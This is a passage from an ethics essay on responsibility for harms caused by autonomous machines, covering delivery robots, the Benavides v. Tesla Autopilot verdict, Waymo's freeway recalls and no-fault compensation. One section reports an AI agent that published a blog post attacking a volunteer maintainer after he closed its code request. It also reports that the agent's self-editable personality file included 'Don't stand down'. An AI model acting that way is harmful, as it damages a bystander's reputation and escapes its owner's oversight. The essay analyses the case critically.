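All three managers think the launch is unsafe, but the company launches anyway. Nobody has lied or been careless. The company has a control gap, because its members' reasons against launching had no effect on what it did. Whoever wrote the company's decision rule is an enabler of the company and may be to blame for not seeing where the rule could lead. The managers aren't entirely blameless either, since any of them could have said before leaving the room that she thought the launch was a mistake.

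Most organisational gaps have more ordinary causes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention a company that has outgrown its management structure, and managers who leave their staff short of supplies or under too much pressure. In their main example, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The people running the machinery have an excuse, because putting those measures in place wasn't their job.

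They conclude that a blameless operator with a blameworthy enabler is a sign, though not proof, of a gap in the organisation. Suppose a supervisor misses a robot that is about to hit someone because her manager has doubled the number of robots she watches to save on wages. Here the sign correctly points to the manager. But a guilty operator, like the one in Tempe, doesn't show that the organisation is sound.

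The philosophers David Copp and Philip Pettit conclude instead that when every member of an organisation has an excuse, the organisation itself must be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that an organisation might respond only to prudential reasons, not moral ones, and would then be exempt from blame as a small child is. This dispute matters less to bystanders than to philosophers, because blaming the company doesn't change its voting rule, and the people who can change the rule have a duty to do so either way.

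### Many hands and the nearest human

The "problem of many hands" arises when a harm results from many contributions, each too small to blame anyone for. Suppose ten teams working on a fleet of vehicles each make a modest compromise, such as a cheaper camera or a slightly shorter braking margin, and each compromise adds 0.02 serious injuries per million km. If the fleet drives 10 million km a year, each compromise causes one serious injury every five years, and together the ten cause all of the fleet's two serious injuries a year.

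Each team can call its share negligible, but somebody should have been responsible for the total. If the company had a safety manager who never added up the figures, her failure wasn't small. If it had no such manager, its directors should have appointed one. This is the sort of indirect blame that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have in mind, and it works well inside a single company but less well when the ten contributors are separate firms that can't see one another's figures. Then only the deployer or a regulator can work out the total, and if each reasonably believes that the other is doing it, perhaps nobody is to blame for the first injuries. Once the total is known, neither has that excuse for later injuries.

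Adding up the figures may not be enough, because flaws can interact. A robot may be able to stop in time with either a slow camera or weak brakes, but not with both. If it then hits someone, each team can truthfully say that its own compromise would have hurt nobody on its own. Finding such a problem requires examining the whole robot, so someone must be given that job too.

When many people contribute to a harm, others tend to blame whoever was closest, because she is easy to find and her mistake is easy to describe. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that the people who enabled the harm are usually far from the scene. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the operator and nobody at Uber. Companies also have an interest in blame falling on the supervisor, because she can take it even for accidents she couldn't prevent. We should ask whether she could have prevented the harm with the time, information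 and workload she had. The operator in Tempe could have, but a supervisor monitoring forty robots probably couldn't, and blaming her wouldn't protect anyone.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The car crashed into an SUV parked on the shoulder with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

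In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), and McGee responsible for the rest. Exlitem's *Jury awards 329m in fatal Florida crash* gives the total award, which breaks down as follows:

| | Share of fault | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | about $86 million | none | about $86 million |
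| Tesla | 33% | about $43 million | $200 million | about $243 million |
| Both | 100% | $129 million | $200 million | $329 million |

McGee does not have to pay the sum assigned to him because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, as Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* notes. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

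The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safety features. It didn't stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, it had no camera to check that they were watching the road, and it didn't brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. They also say that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video, later found to have been staged, that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

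Tesla replied that Autopilot merely assists drivers, that it warns every owner to stay alert, and that McGee's negligence caused the crash. In a statement quoted in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the company said McGee had accepted responsibility "from day one". Business groups supporting Tesla add, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They point out that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane could brake for phantom hazards and be hit from behind. They also fear that punishing a company when a reckless driver misuses its safety technology will discourage others from developing such technology.

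The danger of false braking is a serious objection to one of the three features, but it doesn't apply to the camera or to limits on where Autopilot works. The point about other cars in 2019 is a weak moral defence, because a whole industry can have a control gap. Tesla's warnings were no use to Benavides, because they were addressed to the driver and she was standing beside a parked car.

The hardest question is what McGee would have done in an ordinary car, and nobody can be sure of the answer. If he would have groped for his phone at 62 mph anyway, limits on where Autopilot worked would have made no difference. If he looked down because he trusted Autopilot, Tesla helped to create the inattention that it blames for the crash. Since either could be true, it seems reasonable to blame both of them, with the larger share for McGee. But the percentages only divide the fault for this crash, so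 Tesla's one-third share doesn't mean it had any less of a duty to prevent it.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told that court that liability encourages safer products and doesn't hold back innovation (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict on the grounds that McGee had been reckless (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

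### Whose attitude to risk a machine should have

Unlike the jury in Florida, which judged one crash after it happened, designers have to decide in advance how a machine will behave in thousands of similar situations. This raises what Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the moral proxy problem. A machine that isn't a moral agent makes decisions on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. It could stand in for its user, for the kind of person who used to do the job, or for those who control many machines at once, such as designers and regulators.

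The choice matters most when the machine has to take risks. People are often risk-averse: they accept a somewhat worse result on average to avoid the chance of a terrible one. Thoma thinks this is not always irrational or immoral. But engineers normally design machines to be risk-neutral, aiming for the best result on average.

Suppose a delivery robot skids on ice towards a family of four. If it steers left, it will certainly injure one of them. If it steers for the gap in the middle, it has an 80% chance of missing everybody and a 20% chance of injuring all four. Steering for the gap injures fewer people on average (0.8 rather than 1), but a human courier in the same position might well steer left because she couldn't bear the thought of hitting the whole family.

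The designer has to consider, say, 1,000 such skids. If the robots always steer left, they injure 1,000 people. If they always steer for the gap, they injure about 800, and the chance that they injure more than 1,000 is below 1 in 10,000. Over so many cases, the courier's caution would almost certainly lead to more injuries. Thoma argues that this makes risk neutrality the only reasonable policy from the designer's perspective.

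The designer's perspective seems right here because the family, not the courier, bears the risk. If each family member is equally likely to be the one on the left, each has a 25% chance of injury when the robot steers left and a 20% chance when it steers for the gap, so the designer's policy is safer for all of them.

But this argument assumes that the skids are independent, and robots that run the same software often fail together. Suppose the 20% reflects the designer's doubt about whether the robots can steer on ice at all. Then either every robot gets through the gap or none does, and the policy has a 20% chance of injuring 4,000 people. The designer is in the courier's position with a thousand times as much at stake, so she has good reason to be cautious too. Looking only at the total can also obscure who gets hurt, as it does with the blind residents.

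Some philosophers would rather let owners choose how their machines treat risk, because they think imposing one setting on everybody is paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. How much danger a pedestrian faces is surely not for a car owner alone to decide. She also cites Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who point out that each owner might pick a selfish setting even though everyone would prefer all the settings to be altruistic.

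The choice of perspective also affects who has to answer for an accident. Thoma notes that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a decision that they didn't control and that makes sense only over thousands of cases. If the robot heads for the gap and injures all four, the designer owes the family an explanation, not the customer who ordered dinner.

### An AI agent attacks a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun asked to add a small improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

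Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, says that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions to reduce its volunteers' workload. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and spent longer writing it up than doing it himself would have taken. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and published quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, as the site later admitted.

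The agent's owner came forward anonymously some days later. According to The Decoder, the owner called the project a social experiment, claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared, and apologised. Shambaugh's later post, copied on the Longterm Wiki, adds that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine to protect the owner's personal data. The owner switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The owner didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

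Which duty the owner breached depends on whether the owner ordered the post or the agent wrote it unprompted. Shambaugh thinks this makes little difference, which is true of the danger to people like him. An owner who ordered the post attacked him and breached a first-order duty. An owner who didn't know about it breached the duty of moral control by giving an agent the means to publish attacks on people and then not watching it. The owner had thought about safety, but the virtual machine protected only the owner. The owner owed Shambaugh at least a limit on what the agent could publish about named people, and a quick shutdown once it had attacked him.

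The makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, supplied a "soul" file that describes the agent's personality. The default text included instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking, and the agent could rewrite the file. The owner later couldn't say which model had introduced or changed some of its lines, including "Don't stand down". Owners are free to edit the file, but many will leave the defaults alone, so the makers, like Thoma's designer, have to consider the effects of those defaults across all the agents that use them. They owed Shambaugh a default that required an agent to ask before publishing anything about a real person.

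It is harder to say what the developer of the underlying model owed Shambaugh. He says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks when people ask through their websites, but that this agent did not refuse. A developer should try to make its model refuse both on a website and when running as an agent. But the developer may have seen only a request for a blog post about rejected code, and the owner's switching between providers hid the rest.

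Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants owe their users loyalty and care because users come to rely on them. Shambaugh never used the agent, so this argument doesn't cover him. Lange also holds that duties fall on whoever has the relevant control, and are shared when control is shared. This principle seems just as plausible for duties to bystanders. Here, it places the duties first on the owner, since only the owner could see the whole arrangement and switch it off.

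Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, calls the excuse that the agent did it "responsibility laundering". In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, he proposes that every agent acting in public should have a publicly named human who sets its limits, can stop it and answers for what it does. Shambaugh got an apology but still didn't know the name of the person who made it.

### What experts expect and what companies acknowledge

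The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave governments, regulators and standards bodies the same high responsibility ratings as developers of general-purpose AI on most of the 24 risks. Each group can have nearly the whole duty even when the other does too. One expert wrote that assigning responsibility to the people affected could reinforce the harm, because they lack the power to reduce the risk.

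Saeri and colleagues also explain why those with the most responsibility may not act on it. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. The researchers conclude that voluntary action won't be enough.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, then looked at whether large companies publicly acknowledge the same 24 risks. They read 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and from a random sample of 100 of the next 900. Of the largest 100, 32% didn't acknowledge any AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 didn't either.

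A robot that runs a red light most closely matches the risk that an AI system fails to work reliably. The experts rated deployers' responsibility for this risk at 4.3 out of 5 on average, but only 19% of the deployers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged it. Of the 13 general-purpose developers in that group, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against human goals or values. Overall, the companies that the experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely to mention it than the others.

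Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged any such risk, so at least three described precautions without naming a risk. The companies that did name risks rarely said which precaution was meant for which risk. Outsiders can therefore learn little from these disclosures about how companies manage AI risks. The figures don't measure how careful companies are, because a company may manage a risk without writing about it or write about a risk without acting on it.

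Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a common set of AI risks, and on risks relevant to their industry and their role in making or using AI. They cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report the figures. The delivery company might likewise spend the 6 euros per customer sooner if it had to publish how many blind residents its robots injure.

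## Closing the gap, restricting the system or withdrawing it

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap, which exists when a machine has less control than it needs. Two of these, moral agency and meaningful human control, give the machine more control. The other two, safety barriers and changes to the machine's working conditions, reduce the danger so that it needs less control.

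### Four ways to close a gap

The most ambitious way to close the gap is to make the machine a moral agent that could recognise that a pedestrian matters. Nobody knows how to do this with a delivery robot, and it might not be enough. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks wonder whether such a machine could also have a weak or bad will. The idea is more useful for organisations. The company whose voting rule led it to launch the robots against the judgement of all three managers could let any one of them stop a launch on safety grounds. This would fail if managers learned not to voice their objections.

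Theories of meaningful human control treat a partly autonomous machine and its operators as one system, which can respond to moral reasons even if the machine alone can't. For example, a robot could wait at a broken traffic light until a remote supervisor tells it to cross. This arrangement fails when the supervisor has too little time, information or power to change what happens.

The most obvious repair, a better detector, only partly matches the second way in the list. It serves the same purpose, helping the robot to imitate moral control, but it needs no operator. It is still a measure to raise control, and it fails when the new detector has blind spots of its own.

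Safety barriers can prevent a dangerous event or limit the harm it causes. A robot that never exceeds 3 km/h near people and has a soft bumper may still misidentify a wheelchair as a bin, but the error would do less harm. A barrier fails when the fault that causes the robot's error also disables the barrier. Barriers can also create dangers, since a robot that stops whenever it cannot interpret its surroundings may stop on a tram line.

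The last way is to change the conditions in which the machine works, through law or self-regulation. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of keeping drones away from built-up areas. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, California's new rules for driverless cars let local officials close an area to them during an emergency and require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Such limits fail when conditions change faster than the limits do. For example, a street that was quiet when the company drew its map may have a market on Saturdays.

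### What a human supervisor can do

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person "in the loop" may influence some parts of a process but not those that matter most morally. For example, a supervisor can stop a robot but can't make it detect a wheelchair.

A supervisor may be able to prevent very few injuries. The invented fleet could cover its 10 million km a year with about 300 robots driving 18 hours a day at 5 km/h. If each supervisor watches 40 robots, the company needs eight on duty at a time. Suppose, as before, that the robots make 100 dangerous errors for every serious injury, or 200 a year. One of a supervisor's robots will make such an error about once every 250 hours she works, or once in six working weeks. If she looks at one screen at a time, she has a 1 in 40 chance of watching the right robot when the error begins. Even if supervisors caught every error they were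 watching, the fleet's serious injuries would fall only from 2 a year to 1.95.

Giving every robot its own supervisor wouldn't solve the problem. At 20 euros an hour it would cost 40 million euros a year, eight times what the fleet earns. Each supervisor would also face a dangerous error only about once in five years of full-time work, and few people could stay alert for that long. The operator in Tempe, who had only one car to watch, was looking at her phone.

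Supervisors are more useful when the machine requests help, because they don't have to watch it constantly. But a robot that mistakes a red light for a green one won't send a request. Requests can also arrive all at once, as they did in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers and put out traffic lights. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that many Waymo cars froze, although they were programmed to treat a dead light as an all-way stop, and that there were too few remote staff to deal with them. Cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times. Stopping was meant to be the safe response, but one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, which endangered whoever was waiting for it.

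The invented company could easily make the same mistake. If each of its 300 robots needs two minutes of help every ten hours, the company's eight supervisors are busy for an eighth of their time, and a manager might think there are too many of them. But if a power cut leaves all the robots needing help at once, the last one waits more than an hour.

A supervisor who can't prevent accidents may still get the blame for them. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) defend the principle that people are blameworthy only for things within their control, but they allow that we may ask people to account for things outside it. If a man suddenly slaps you, it's fair to ask him why, even if it turns out he had a seizure. Likewise, the company may ask a supervisor what she saw, but it shouldn't blame her for an error on a screen she had a 1 in 40 chance of watching. Santoni de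 Sio and van den Hoven add that courts may find it hard to hold people legally responsible when they lacked the relevant control.

The company can test whether its supervisors protect anybody by staging errors on their screens and counting how many they correct in time. If the supervisors correct most of the errors, the company can take that into account when it estimates the risk. If they correct hardly any, it should estimate the risk as though nobody were watching, and shouldn't present the supervisors as the people responsible for safety.

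### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. At the time, one of its engineering directors said that higher speeds make collisions more severe and that construction and police activity can differ on freeways, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Within a year, its cars had repeatedly failed in these conditions.

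In the 2026 timeline below, the spring events come from Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The autumn events come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong on the later filings.

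| Date | What the cars did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into freeway work zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could respond better to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, updated its software and began returning on 25 June |
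| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes | Waymo narrowed its operating conditions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries | Waymo tightened the limits on 10 and 11 November |
| 11 November | | California banned driverless Waymos from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | | Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

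California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The DMV pointed to three cars that entered a construction closure on 5 November, and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. Waymo answered that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

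This answer is weak. At 95% confidence, eleven entries without an injury rule out only injury rates above about 24% per entry. Waymo's good overall record excludes freeways, so it doesn't support the answer either. And eleven entries after a recall for the same kind of failure are hard to call isolated.

A weakness in the June repair may have contributed. The repair combined software that recognised work zones better, lower speeds inside them, more help from remote staff and better information about planned closures. But according to the NHTSA filing, a car would slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. A car that failed to detect the cones could therefore also fail to slow down. The information about planned closures didn't depend on what the car detected, but it wouldn't include a police officer slowing traffic.

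The November restriction was enough to protect freeway workers, since a car that stays off the freeway can't hit anybody working there. Waymo was right to extend it beyond California, because the earlier failures in Phoenix had shown that the problem wasn't limited to that state. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that freeway routes had cut some Bay Area trips by as much as half, so some riders faced longer trips under the restriction. But that is a small loss compared with the danger to workers.

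Waymo kept its service on city streets, which also seems right as a response to the problem with closed freeway lanes. Taking every car off the road would have brought back human drivers, who injure far more pedestrians per mile. But two other failures concerned ordinary streets. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of him behind passing traffic, drove on and crashed. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the company began updating its cars for the second recall in mid-September and finished in early November.

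The other failure is that Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Federal investigators are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to fix this, and most of the violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This looks uncomfortably like the freeway case, except that the people at risk are children. Waymo could keep its cars off school bus routes at pick-up times until it can show that it has solved the problem. It probably owes children this restriction, which would be narrow, because it has already had one chance to repair the fault.

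Waymo restricted freeway driving too late. In May, it did so a day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In the autumn, it waited until the eighth entry to narrow its operations, and three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. If it had stopped all freeway rides on 6 November, those three entries would not have happened. Waymo could fairly excuse the first entry by saying that the cones may have been badly placed and that it needed time to investigate, but this would not excuse the eighth, especially after a recall.

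A restriction can be imposed quickly and still be too narrow. On 20 April, an empty Waymo drove into flood water, and the same day the company restricted driving in places at risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

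At the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent fix for closed freeway lanes. The DMV will lift its ban only when the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A short period without incidents shouldn't be enough. The eleven entries happened over 40 days. If the cars drove the same amount over another 40 days without an entry, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate had fallen by about three quarters. It would probably show even less, since the cars tend to make the same mistake together. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which is a better way to gather evidence than sending empty cars past road workers.

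### When to withdraw a system

Robert Sparrow worried that autonomous machines would leave nobody to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks attribute to him the view that we might have to refrain from deploying such machines, which they call fatalism. They reply that fatalists wrongly assume the risk must be too high, when there are several ways to make it acceptable.

This reply doesn't fully answer Sparrow's argument, which concerns blame rather than the size of the risk. But that focus on blame also makes his argument a poor guide to when a company should withdraw a machine. It would forbid a very safe robot whose rare accidents were nobody's fault and allow a dangerous one whose accidents were clearly someone's fault, even though bystanders would be better off with the safe robot.

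Rejecting a system outright is easier to defend when the system is a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the objection that it is wrong in principle to let a machine, however advanced, control whether a human being lives or dies. Someone who accepts this has a reason to reject autonomous weapons no matter how accurate they become. The objection has much less force against delivery robots, because people don't use them to decide whom to kill.

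The reply that risk can be managed is less reassuring than it sounds, because having several measures to try does not mean that one of them will work. Strict enough limits on where a robot may go will close any gap, since a robot locked in a depot endangers nobody in the street, but confining it that way amounts to withdrawing it.

A duty to withdraw follows from what it means to be responsible for an outcome. Van de Poel and Sand quote Robert Goodin's account of "seeing to it" that something happens. The responsible person must satisfy herself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change or replace it when it no longer seems likely to succeed. A company that must keep its robots from endangering people too much therefore has to check that a fix works, try something else if it fails, and withdraw the robots if nothing works. Lacking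 control over what the robots detect is no excuse, because the company still controls whether they go out.

A company should withdraw a system if it can't show that repairing, guarding or restricting it has brought the risk to bystanders down to an acceptable level. The company bears the burden of proof, so it needn't be certain that the system is too dangerous before withdrawing it. Regulators can enforce this duty if a company won't act. According to a California State Assembly paper, the robotaxi company Cruise lost its permits to offer rides and to test without a human operator.

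However, if withdrawing the system would put bystanders in greater danger because something worse would replace it, the company may keep it running while it looks for a repair. Users' interests also count, and they count for more when the robots deliver blood than when they deliver meals. People who rely on a service can reasonably ask for notice and help finding a substitute, but not for strangers to keep facing a serious danger for users' convenience.

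### If the robots' fix fails

Suppose the invented company installs its fix, and two people suffer serious injuries in the following year. The chance of two or more such injuries is about 9% if the fix works as promised and about 59% if it does nothing. The company should act as though the fix has failed until it can show otherwise, even though the injuries don't prove that it has.

It could keep the robots off the most dangerous streets. Let's say that three quarters of the injuries to blind residents and wheelchair users happen on streets that account for 30% of the robots' driving. Couriers on mopeds would take over half the deliveries the robots stopped making, and would impose the same risk per delivery as before:

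| | Serious injuries a year | Yearly risk to a blind resident or wheelchair user | Yearly risk to anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on after the fix fails | 2 | 200 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| Keep off the worst streets | about 1.6 | about 51 in a million | about 2.6 in a million |
| Withdraw all the robots | 2 | 4 in a million | 4 in a million |

Continuing to operate the robots as they are is the hardest option to defend. It injures as many people as withdrawing them would, but half of those injuries fall on 1% of the population. Its only advantages are the company's profit, the customers' convenience and a 2-in-a-million reduction in everybody else's risk.

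The fewest people are injured if the company keeps its fleet off the worst streets, and a blind resident then faces about the same risk as with a working fix. If the repaired fleet was acceptable, this restriction probably is too, as long as the company keeps looking for a better repair. Some customers on those streets may be blind, and the company should send them a courier at the same price.

This solution works only because the injuries cluster on a few streets. If they occurred evenly across the city, the company would have to give up three quarters of its driving to protect blind residents equally well, and it would have no good reason to expose some neighbourhoods rather than others to the remaining danger. It should then take all the robots off the pavement until it has a fix that works.

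## Compensating people harmed by the remaining risk

Suppose the fix works, and the hypothetical fleet now seriously injures one person every two years, even though the company has taken every precaution anyone could require. A child runs out from behind a parked van, and a robot breaks her leg despite braking as hard as any machine could. Nobody did anything wrong, but if the company owes her nothing, her family has to bear the cost of an injury caused by a service they may never have used.

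The company could afford to pay full compensation. If that comes to 300,000 euros per injury, the company would pay an average of 150,000 euros a year, or 1.50 euros per customer. At 1 million euros per injury, it would pay 5 euros per customer.

### Paying for the risk or for the injury

Endörfer asks what we owe Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on his field. In this example, the airlines have already taken every precaution, and ten million people who never fly live under flight paths. Each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten will be hurt.

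Both kinds of contractualist want the airlines to offer compensation. Ex ante contractualists, who judge people's prospects beforehand, want it because it improves the prospects of everyone under the flight paths. Ex post contractualists, who consider the person who will be hurt, want it because it reduces his loss. They need the payment to be nearly full, because otherwise his complaint will still outweigh a passenger's complaint about having to stay on the ground. Endörfer takes his standard of full compensation from Nozick, which is that Jeb should end up no worse off than he would have been without the accident.

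Suppose compensating a victim costs $500,000. The airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or they could pay 50 cents to everybody under the flight paths and nothing more to the people who are hit. Before anyone knows who will be hit, each scheme has an expected value of 50 cents per person, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to insist on the first. If the airlines raise the universal payment to a dollar, she has to prefer the second, even though Jeb would then get only a dollar for losing his arm. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection to ex ante contractualism.

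By the same reasoning, the delivery company could value each injury at 300,000 euros, pay each blind resident and wheelchair user 15 euros a year and everyone else 15 cents, and then owe nothing to the child with the broken leg.

An ex ante contractualist might reply that we also have a duty to help injured people. If this duty covers only hospital care, Jeb still lacks the income and the artificial arm that others could easily have given him. If it is generous enough to replace the $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on it too and permit flying, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage, that it forbids less. Paying people both before and after the injury doesn't help either, because beforehand, 50 cents plus a promise of $500,000 if they are injured is worth exactly as much as a flat dollar.

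The best reply appeals to risk aversion. Money matters more to someone who has just lost an arm, so most people would rather have the promise of compensation than the 50 cents. Endörfer answers that a large enough sum would change their minds, and suggests $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the victims would cost about $5 million. He points out that contractualists can object only to what each contributor pays, not to the total, and that each contribution may be small. But if ten million passengers shared the $100 billion, each would owe $10,000 instead of 50 cents, and any of them could reasonably refuse.

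His argument still holds because he doesn't need such a large sum. People might well accept $5 to go uninsured against a one in a million risk, and no passenger has a strong complaint about paying an extra $4.50. Risk aversion also seems to be the wrong reason to pay Jeb. He should get the money because he lost an arm, not because people in his position would have liked to be insured.

Paying people for bearing a risk still has some value. A payment of 15 euros a year would give a blind resident who never orders anything at least some return for the risk, but it wouldn't settle what the company owes her if a robot breaks her hip.

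### Reasons to pay without fault

The case of Jeb suggests that somebody should pay the injured child, but a public fund could do that just as well as the company. One reason to choose the company is that it profits from the robots, and whoever profits from a risk should bear its costs. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) similarly calls liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern production fairly.

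This reason is weaker when nobody profits. If a charity ran the robots at a loss to carry blood to hospitals, the child's injury would be just as bad and her family would need the money just as much. The patients would benefit, but they shouldn't have to pay, so public money might be fairer. The appeal to profit therefore helps decide who should pay, but it doesn't explain why the child should be compensated.

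McCarthy's case of the man who justifiably takes his neighbour's drug but still owes her something for it suggests that the company may likewise be entitled to run its robots and still owe the child compensation. But it is hard to say which right the company infringed. If it was a right against risk, the company owes all 500,000 residents for the risk, which brings back the 15 euros and the 15 cents. Anyone who made toast would also owe his neighbour a tiny sum each time. So the debt to the child has to come from the injury itself. That seems right, but only if a person can infringe a right through an accident he couldn't reasonably have prevented, which many philosophers would deny.

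Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful. A company that pays only when it is at fault has no financial reason to do more than the law requires. If it pays for every injury, it gains from any precaution that costs less than the compensation it saves, including precautions that no regulator has thought of. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, says in *AI and the Law* (2025) that one purpose of product liability is to place responsibility on those in the supply chain who are best able to reduce harm and insure against it. But a fine would make a company just as careful without giving the child anything.

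These reasons are more convincing together. The child should get the money because a machine that somebody chose to send down her street injured her, and the company should pay because it and its customers benefit from the machine. Making the company pay also gives it an incentive to be careful, which is a useful extra.

### Paying two victims a year instead of buying the fix

The company might now go back to its unrepaired fleet and offer to compensate both of its victims each year instead of spending 600,000 euros on the fix. Whether this saves money depends on how much it has to pay them:

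| Compensation per victim | Yearly cost without the fix | Yearly cost with the fix | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 euros | 600,000 euros | 750,000 euros | No fix |
| 400,000 euros | 800,000 euros | 800,000 euros | Neither |
| 1,000,000 euros | 2,000,000 euros | 1,100,000 euros | Fix |
| 1,000,000 euros, but only one victim in three succeeds in claiming | about 667,000 euros | about 767,000 euros | No fix |

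The last row matters because the incentive to be careful depends on victims getting paid. If claims are hard to prove, even generous compensation may not persuade a company to repair its robots.

Suppose the company pays every victim in full and still finds this cheaper than the fix. Endörfer comes uncomfortably close to permitting this, because he would allow even highly risky activities, other things being equal, if the victims are properly compensated. If full compensation really leaves a woman with a broken hip no worse off, she no longer has a complaint, and the strongest remaining complaint is a customer's about paying 6 euros for the fix.

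He does set limits. Nobody may load five chambers of a six-chambered gun and fire it at a stranger's legs, even if they then pay for the damage, because people can reject such conduct for reasons other than the injury, such as the threat to their autonomy. Without this limit, compensation would be, in the philosopher Peter Railton's words, "a toll one must pay in order to get on with it". The delivery company's conduct is less bad than the gunman's because it isn't aiming at anyone. But like the gunman, it has decided, without asking people, that it may injure them if it compensates them.

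Second, money often can't make up for the loss. If one serious injury in 20 is fatal, the unrepaired fleet kills somebody about every ten years and the repaired fleet about every forty, and no payment can compensate the person who died. A survivor may have months of pain or never again feel safe walking alone. Under Cai's condition, people can reject a risk when a similar benefit is available at lower risk. This also counts against the company, because customers would still have the service if the company bought the fix.

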